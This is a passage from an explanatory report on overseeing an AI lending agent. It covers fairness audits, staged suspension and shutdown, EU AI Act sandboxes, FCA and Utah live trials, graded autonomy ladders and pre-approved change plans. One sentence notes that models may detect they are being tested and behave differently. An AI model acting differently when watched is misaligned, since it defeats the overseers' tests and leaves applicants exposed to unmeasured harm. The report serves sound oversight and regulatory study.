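An alarm is evidence of a gap, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination or identify the cause. The bank can start by giving the agent the same invented applications it used before launch. If the agent now treats them differently, the agent has changed, and the bank may be able to find in the log which model or note caused the change. If the agent treats them as before, the applicant pool has probably changed, or the cause is something that invented applicants don't experience, such as a long wait.

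Meanwhile, the agent may still be treating people unfairly. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose responding in stages, first monitoring the agent more closely, then reducing its authority, then isolating it from live systems, and finally shutting it down. Dussert's system automatically suspends a model when its score falls too low, and a person has to approve a model before it goes into use. The bank should also reopen the cases the agent decided while the gap was growing, because fixing the agent doesn't help people it has already refused.

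After a repair, the sceptic starts again with £1, and the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm applies separately to each new test. If the bank restarts the test after each quarterly retraining, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten quarters can reach 40%. The bank could use a stricter alarm level for each quarter, but detection would be slower.

If a bank shut the agent down after every alarm, each false alarm would delay loans for everyone, and the bank would be tempted to set its limits too loosely. A less disruptive response, such as having officers decide a sample of the affected group's applications for a week, makes it easier to act on early evidence.

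Someone also needs the authority to act on what an audit finds. Jenkins and colleagues call today's compliance tools "nascent support infrastructure", which can't replace human judgement. They list as open questions who should watch for drift, who may suspend an agent, and what evidence should be enough to approve it again. A bank can answer these for itself before launch by naming a manager and writing down what that person must do at each alarm level. If it waits until the first alarm, the people who depend on the agent will have a strong reason to delay the decision by asking for more data.

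## Can regulators approve an agent in stages?

Audit results matter more if an agent's permission to act depends on them, but under most approvals, a firm shows that its product meets the requirements and can then use it until something goes wrong. A regulator could grant permission gradually to an agent that keeps changing. The regulator could supervise a trial with a limited number of applicants, let the agent do more as its record improves, or approve certain changes in advance. Each method needs evidence about how the agent treats different groups, and few existing schemes have published any.

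### Entering and leaving an AI Act sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision. The idea began in British financial technology in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The AI Act requires every EU country to have a working sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. Spain's opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used that experience to write guidance on complying with the Act.

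To enter the sandbox, the bank would apply to its national authority, perhaps with the company that built the loan agent. *Article 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authority to use transparent and fair selection criteria and answer within three months. The two sides then agree on a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, conditions and length. A useful plan for the loan agent would say how many real applicants it may handle, which groups the bank will compare, and how large a gap between them would end the trial.

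Under Article 57, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the bank remains liable for any damage the sandbox trial causes to others. But it faces no administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It is also protected from fines under another law, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the agent and gave guidance. The sandbox authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

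Other sandboxes can go further by including temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, The Brussels Times reports in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds in December 2026. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the European Commission's original, non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. In a lending trial, an exemption from paperwork might do little harm, but an exemption from discrimination law would remove the protection that the trial ought to be testing.

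At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the bank did and what both sides learned. Outside assessors and enforcement authorities must take the report "positively into account". Banks assess their own credit systems rather than using outside assessors, so the report would help the bank most if an authority later investigated the agent.

The high-risk duties for lending start on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to answer the bank, the bank will have only one month for testing before then.

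### Testing on real applicants

The AI Act also allows tests on real people outside a sandbox. Under the amended *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the bank would send a testing plan to the authority that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last six months, and the bank can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

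Applicants must give informed consent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, the bank must tell them the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Even before the July 2026 amendment, the bank also had to be able to reverse or disregard any decision the agent made, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 60*.

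An officer can reverse a refusal the next day, but the harm from a loan that someone can't repay is much harder to undo. The safest way to meet the condition would be to hold every offer until an officer has checked that the applicant can afford the loan. The applicants who consent to the trial may also differ from those who don't. If self-employed applicants are more wary of an experimental system, the trial will include too few of them to show how the agent treats them.

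Testing an agent on old records avoids the need to recruit applicants, but sandbox rules limit how a participant can use those records. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, and that the participant must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough. A benefits office could use such records to check whether an agent repeats past unfair refusals, but it could not reopen those people's claims based on the test.

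Both of the Act's routes are for systems not yet on the market or in service. This suits a static model, which should behave after launch as it did in the trial, but the loan agent will do most of its learning after the trial ends.

### Live trials in Britain and Utah

The FCA runs a scheme called AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in British financial markets. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. The first cohort included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit. FCA staff and Advai, a technical partner, helped these firms with questions such as how to evaluate an AI system and monitor it once it is live.

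The second cohort has eight members, including Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and the credit bureau Experian. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that their trials involve real customers in a controlled live market, with uses such as credit score information and payments made by agents. It doesn't list an agent that decides on loans. Such an agent would be an obvious candidate for a later cohort, since Albu reports that agents that arrange borrowing quickly and on a large scale are among the FCA's main concerns.

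Testing for the second cohort began in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation to follow in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). That evaluation could provide guidance on how to measure fairness in practice, which firms told the FCA they lacked, according to Financial Institutions News. The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from live testing.

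Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for one company for a limited time. In January 2026, the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew medicines in that class without a doctor's approval.

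The threshold of 250 is a clear rule, but it gives much better evidence about patients overall than about any one group. If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate is probably below 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If one patient in twenty belongs to a minority group, only about 12 of the 250 renewals come from that group. Twelve renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 22% in that group.

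### What have sandboxes measured?

Evaluations of earlier sandboxes mostly looked at effects on firms and regulators. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment, and an OECD report that says they may help authorities talk to new companies. The World Bank found similar benefits but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them. None of these measures would detect discrimination, since a lender can attract more investment while refusing creditworthy people from one group. Evaluations that compare results for different groups of customers are hard to find.

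Even the benefits for regulators are uncertain. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Allen of a decade of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that participating firms' gains improved the wider regulatory system. *MARLA* concludes that regulators need to set their objectives beforehand, keep negative results, collect evidence in comparable forms, and have a way to turn findings into new guidance or rules.

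MARLA is a proposed way to organise this in five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. For the loan agent, mapping would turn a legal requirement, such as checking for illegal discrimination, into something testable, such as a limit on the difference in document requests between similar applicants. The bank would then run the test and report the results in a form that others could compare. Regulators would look for patterns across many reports and, if necessary, change their guidance. The stages run at different speeds, because a firm can change its tests within days while amending the law takes years.

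One of the researchers' two pilots did measure a form of bias, though not in a sandbox. Banque Internationale à Luxembourg let them test Berry, its customer service chatbot. The bank's staff helped expand the list of sensitive categories from seven to eleven and sketched more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. After thousands of runs, the researchers found no overt discrimination. But Berry's safety filter rejected some requests as inappropriate when they mentioned one community, and allowed equivalent requests that mentioned another.

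The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. The AI Act didn't require a report to a regulator, because the problem was not a serious incident. So if the researchers hadn't published, other banks with similar filters would have learned nothing from it. A lending regulator that wants to learn about small, common forms of unfairness would have to ask for reports of them.

The other pilot took place in a trial sandbox with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps firms assess data protection risks. It tested how accurate the agent was in three languages and whether users could trick it into accepting incomplete answers. The pilot didn't compare groups of people. Covenance had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests, and no data protection specialist was available to check the expected answers.

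Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the Commission's AI Office, don't claim that MARLA improved either project. They also leave open how to translate a legal duty into a test, which is the hardest part for fairness. A shared report format would help regulators compare lenders' results, but only if the lenders had measured the same thing. The Act adds another obstacle by letting firms refuse to share their exit reports with the Commission or the public, and firms with embarrassing results have the most reason to refuse. Making a report public also requires the national authority's agreement.

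### Can a short trial reveal slow harm?

A trial can quickly find large differences in treatment. Suppose 1,000 people apply during a six-month trial of the loan agent, and 100 of them belong to a minority group. With 100 pairs of applicants, the betting test from the previous section would usually detect a gap between approval rates of 50% and 31%, but not one between 50% and 45%.

Slow drift is harder to find. In the earlier example, the ratio between two groups' approval rates starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.02 with each quarterly update. After a year, the longest test that Article 60 allows, the ratio is still 0.87. It falls below the four-fifths threshold only after two years. An auditor who looked at the trend might notice the problem in the first year, but one who checked only whether the agent met the threshold would pass it.

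Most of the harm from bad loans would also come after the trial. Suppose the agent makes 500 three-year loans at an even pace over six months, and 50 of the borrowers will eventually default, at times spread evenly over the three years. The average loan is only three months old when the trial ends, so about four of the 50 defaults will have happened, which is far too few to compare groups.

The bank could give the agent several years of invented applications and outcomes within a few days. The hiring game in Toma City used this method on a small scale, and it revealed stereotypes within 40 rounds. At 500 applications a day, three years of work is 375,000 applications, which would cost £37,500 to simulate at 10p each. A bank could easily afford that, but a start-up like Covenance might not. The results would depend on how realistically the invented applicants repaid their loans or gave up.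 Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

A regulator could deal with the remaining uncertainty by attaching conditions to the bank's exit from the sandbox. The bank could start lending, but would have to report repayment and drop-outs by group after one, two and three years. This would require the regulator to keep staff on the case long after the trial, when newer applicants also need their time.

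### Authority that grows with a good record

The bank could increase the agent's authority step by step instead of granting full permission after one trial. The two scales in Safin and Balta help define the steps. On the autonomy scale, the person's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. On the agency scale, the system first only reasons about text it is given. It then gains safe internal tools, read access to outside sources, the ability to make changes that are easy to undo, and finally the ability to make ones that are hard to undo.

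A possible ladder for the loan agent looks like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Autonomy | Agency | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Reads applications and records decisions that nobody acts on | 5 | 3 | Agrees with officers' independent decisions equally often in each group |
| Drafts | Prepares offers and document requests for an officer to approve | 4 | 4 | Officers rarely correct it, and gaps between groups stay within limits |
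| Small loans | Issues loans of up to £2,000 by itself and drafts the rest | 5 for small loans, 4 for others | 5 for small loans, 4 for others | Drop-outs and early repayments also stay within limits |
| Full authority | Issues all offers and refusals within a fixed price range | 5 | 5 | Continued audits |

The agent starts with the highest level of autonomy, but it can't affect anyone in the shadow stage because its access is read-only. Safin and Balta consider this combination workable even under strict rules. Regulators can't learn from this stage whether the agent's requests would make applicants give up, because it doesn't send any. And agreement with officers is good evidence only if the officers are fair.

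Safin and Balta describe two ways to bring a person back into the process. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step every time. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop and ask a person, for example because the documents contradict each other. Checkpoints are easier to audit, while escalation saves time if most cases are simple.

Limiting which decisions an agent may make alone can treat groups unequally, and so can escalating uncertain cases. Suppose the agent may approve loans by itself but must send every refusal to an officer. This protects people from a wrong refusal. But with the approval rates of 50% and 31% from the earlier example, 50% of group A and 69% of group B would have to wait for the officer. Escalation may have a similar effect, since an agent is likely to be less certain about people with short credit histories. The bank should therefore compare the groups' waiting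 times as well as their results.

Singapore's government has published the best-known official guidance on this subject. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in January 2026, asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can reach and do
- make named people meaningfully accountable, with human approval at important points
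- use technical controls and tests throughout the agent's life
- give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

The framework recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them in use. Because it is voluntary, a bank in Singapore that followed it would still decide for itself when to give its agent more authority. The framework also doesn't set a limit on the gap between groups or a number of cases an agent must pass. Utah's agreement with Doctronic did set a number of cases, which the company could not lower on its own.

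### When should authority shrink?

A good record is evidence about the agent that earned it. A human loan officer with ten years of fair decisions will probably be fair next month, but the loan agent may have a different underlying model by then. Authority should therefore depend on the version as well as the record. For the loan agent, the bank could write down rules like these before launch:

- If the vendor replaces the language model, the agent goes back to drafting until it has passed the original tests again.
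- If an audit alarm sounds for any group, officers take over the type of decision that caused it.
- If the agent gains a new tool, it uses that tool only with approval at first.
- If nobody has tested the agent for three months, it loses the power to issue loans by itself.

Under the last rule, authority expires unless someone renews it, so a busy bank cannot keep an untested agent at full authority by doing nothing. The bank should also make authority harder to regain than to lose. Otherwise an agent close to the limit could switch between stages every few weeks, and applicants' treatment would depend on when they applied.

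A bank can reduce the agent's authority only if somebody can take over its work. If the agent handles 500 applications a day and a loan officer needs 20 minutes for each, the bank would need about 21 officers to replace it. A bank that had dismissed its officers would have to stop lending or leave a suspect agent in charge. A regulator could require the bank to show, before each increase in the agent's authority, that it could reverse the increase within a day.

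The regulator also needs a reliable way to test whether an agent can be trusted with its authority. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) presents a set of tests for agents that answer questions about the FCA's rules. The tests measure whether the agent cites real rules, bases its answers on them, uses the required format, refers the right questions to a person, follows a list of principles and avoids unsafe actions. Separate software can block an answer that has no citation and force the agent to refer the question to a person.

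In the first run, a simple baseline program with no trained language model answered 12 questions. The blocking software cut the rate of unsafe actions from 33% (four questions) to 8% (one question). The share of questions correctly referred to a person rose from 0% to 67%, apparently two out of three.

Sarkar then tested a small language model twice on the same eight questions, with nominally identical settings. It referred 100% of the relevant questions to a person in one run and 50% in the other, apparently a difference of one question. Extra training to improve its answers seemed to make referrals worse in the first run and better in the second. The blocking software didn't intervene in either run. Sarkar treats this instability as the main finding and concludes that pilots this small can't show whether a change to an agent helped.

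A regulator would need far larger tests. To reliably distinguish an agent that refers 90% of the cases it should from one that refers 95%, the regulator would have to test each agent on about 430 cases that should be referred. Sarkar's list of principles includes reducing bias, but none of the six measurements compares groups of people, so an agent could score perfectly on all of them while asking only self-employed applicants for two years of tax returns.

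### Changes approved in advance

If the agent's authority had to be approved again for every new version, the bank might avoid useful updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this problem. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

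The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make, in enough detail to test each one. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, checking its performance and releasing the update. Finally, in an impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

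Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans as the old one and does no worse for women or older patients. The company couldn't use the plan to make the software detect brain tumours instead, because the device must keep its intended use.

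The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, but only a minority have such a plan. Many manufacturers don't expect to change their models often, so they have little reason to prepare one.

This kind of plan would work well for scheduled retraining of the bank's credit model. Unlike a plan under the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance, it would have an outside reviewer, who could object if the bank set its fairness limit too low or tested only large groups.

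The loan agent's other changes are harder to list, since they include notes it hasn't written and language models its vendor hasn't built. The bank could instead list limits on the effects of these changes, as it might under the AI Act. But a regulator that approved only limits would accept any behaviour within them, including forms of unfairness that nobody thought to measure.

The bank could make the agent's notes more predictable by delaying them. Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which an agent's changes wait before they take effect. The bank could apply this to the agent's own memory by queuing new notes and testing the agent once a week with and without them on 5,000 invented applications. If the batch passed, the bank would release it. If not, staff could divide it to find the harmful notes. At 10p per application, each run would cost £500, so the weekly comparison would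 cost £1,000. Testing 20 notes a day separately would cost at least £10,000 a day.

This turns constant learning into a series of small updates, which the FDA's method can handle. The agent would learn up to a week late, which matters little in lending because repayment takes years. The delay would matter more for an agent that had to react to a new type of fraud within hours. The plan still wouldn't cover feedback within a single application, but the bank could test it before launch because it disappears when the case closes.

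A harder problem is that, because of selective feedback, the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctors can usually establish whether a scan showed a stroke, so the manufacturer can build a test set with known results. The bank can show that a new version approves similar invented applicants at similar rates, but not that it has stopped turning away creditworthy people. An advance plan for lending would therefore need to include some exploratory loans. Otherwise, the plan would allow updates based on data that already contain the old version's mistakes.

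### Capture, unequal access and experiments on the public

A regulator that spends a year helping a firm improve its agent may become reluctant to find fault with it. This is a form of capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Act adds to the risk by requiring authorities to use their discretion in sandboxes "with the objective of supporting innovation". The usual reply is that authorities keep their full powers, including the power to stop a trial, but this would be more convincing if officials who had not worked with the firm made the final decision and if the firm could not keep the exit report secret.

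Countries could also compete to be lenient. Marcelin warns that providers may choose the least strict sandbox, and Article 58 makes this more attractive because every EU country must recognise participation in any of them. The Commission's common rules are meant to prevent large differences between sandboxes, but they don't ensure that a small authority has as many experts as a large one. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identifies three main challenges, which are the authorities' capacity, coordination between countries, and making sandboxes attractive to providers. The need to attract providers makes it harder for authorities to be strict, because firms take part voluntarily.

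Access is unequal too. Only 15 firms have places in the FCA's two cohorts, and many of them belong to large financial groups. Participants get advice that their competitors don't, and customers may take participation as a sign of approval. The AI Act lets small firms into sandboxes free of charge, but as Covenance found, that doesn't cover computing costs. Buscemi and colleagues suggest shared infrastructure or cost-sharing, so that the evidence doesn't come mainly from firms that can afford large tests. Authorities can also share the benefits by publishing what they learn, as Spain did.

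The most serious objection is that trials experiment on the public. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) criticises the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and says this makes the rules less stable. Someone who needs money urgently may not feel free to refuse a trial, and people with the fewest other lenders will find refusing hardest.

The alternative, however, is often a launch without a trial, which is also an experiment on the public, but with more people, no consent and perhaps no record of the results. A supervised trial is easier to defend if applicants can decline to take part without disadvantage, so the bank must offer them an officer's decision just as quickly and on equally good terms. The bank should also pay for mistakes. It is liable for damage under the AI Act, but an applicant would still have to prove a claim under ordinary liability law.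 As a condition of entry, a regulator could require the bank to compensate anyone the agent wrongly refuses or overcharges during the trial, without proof that the bank was at fault.
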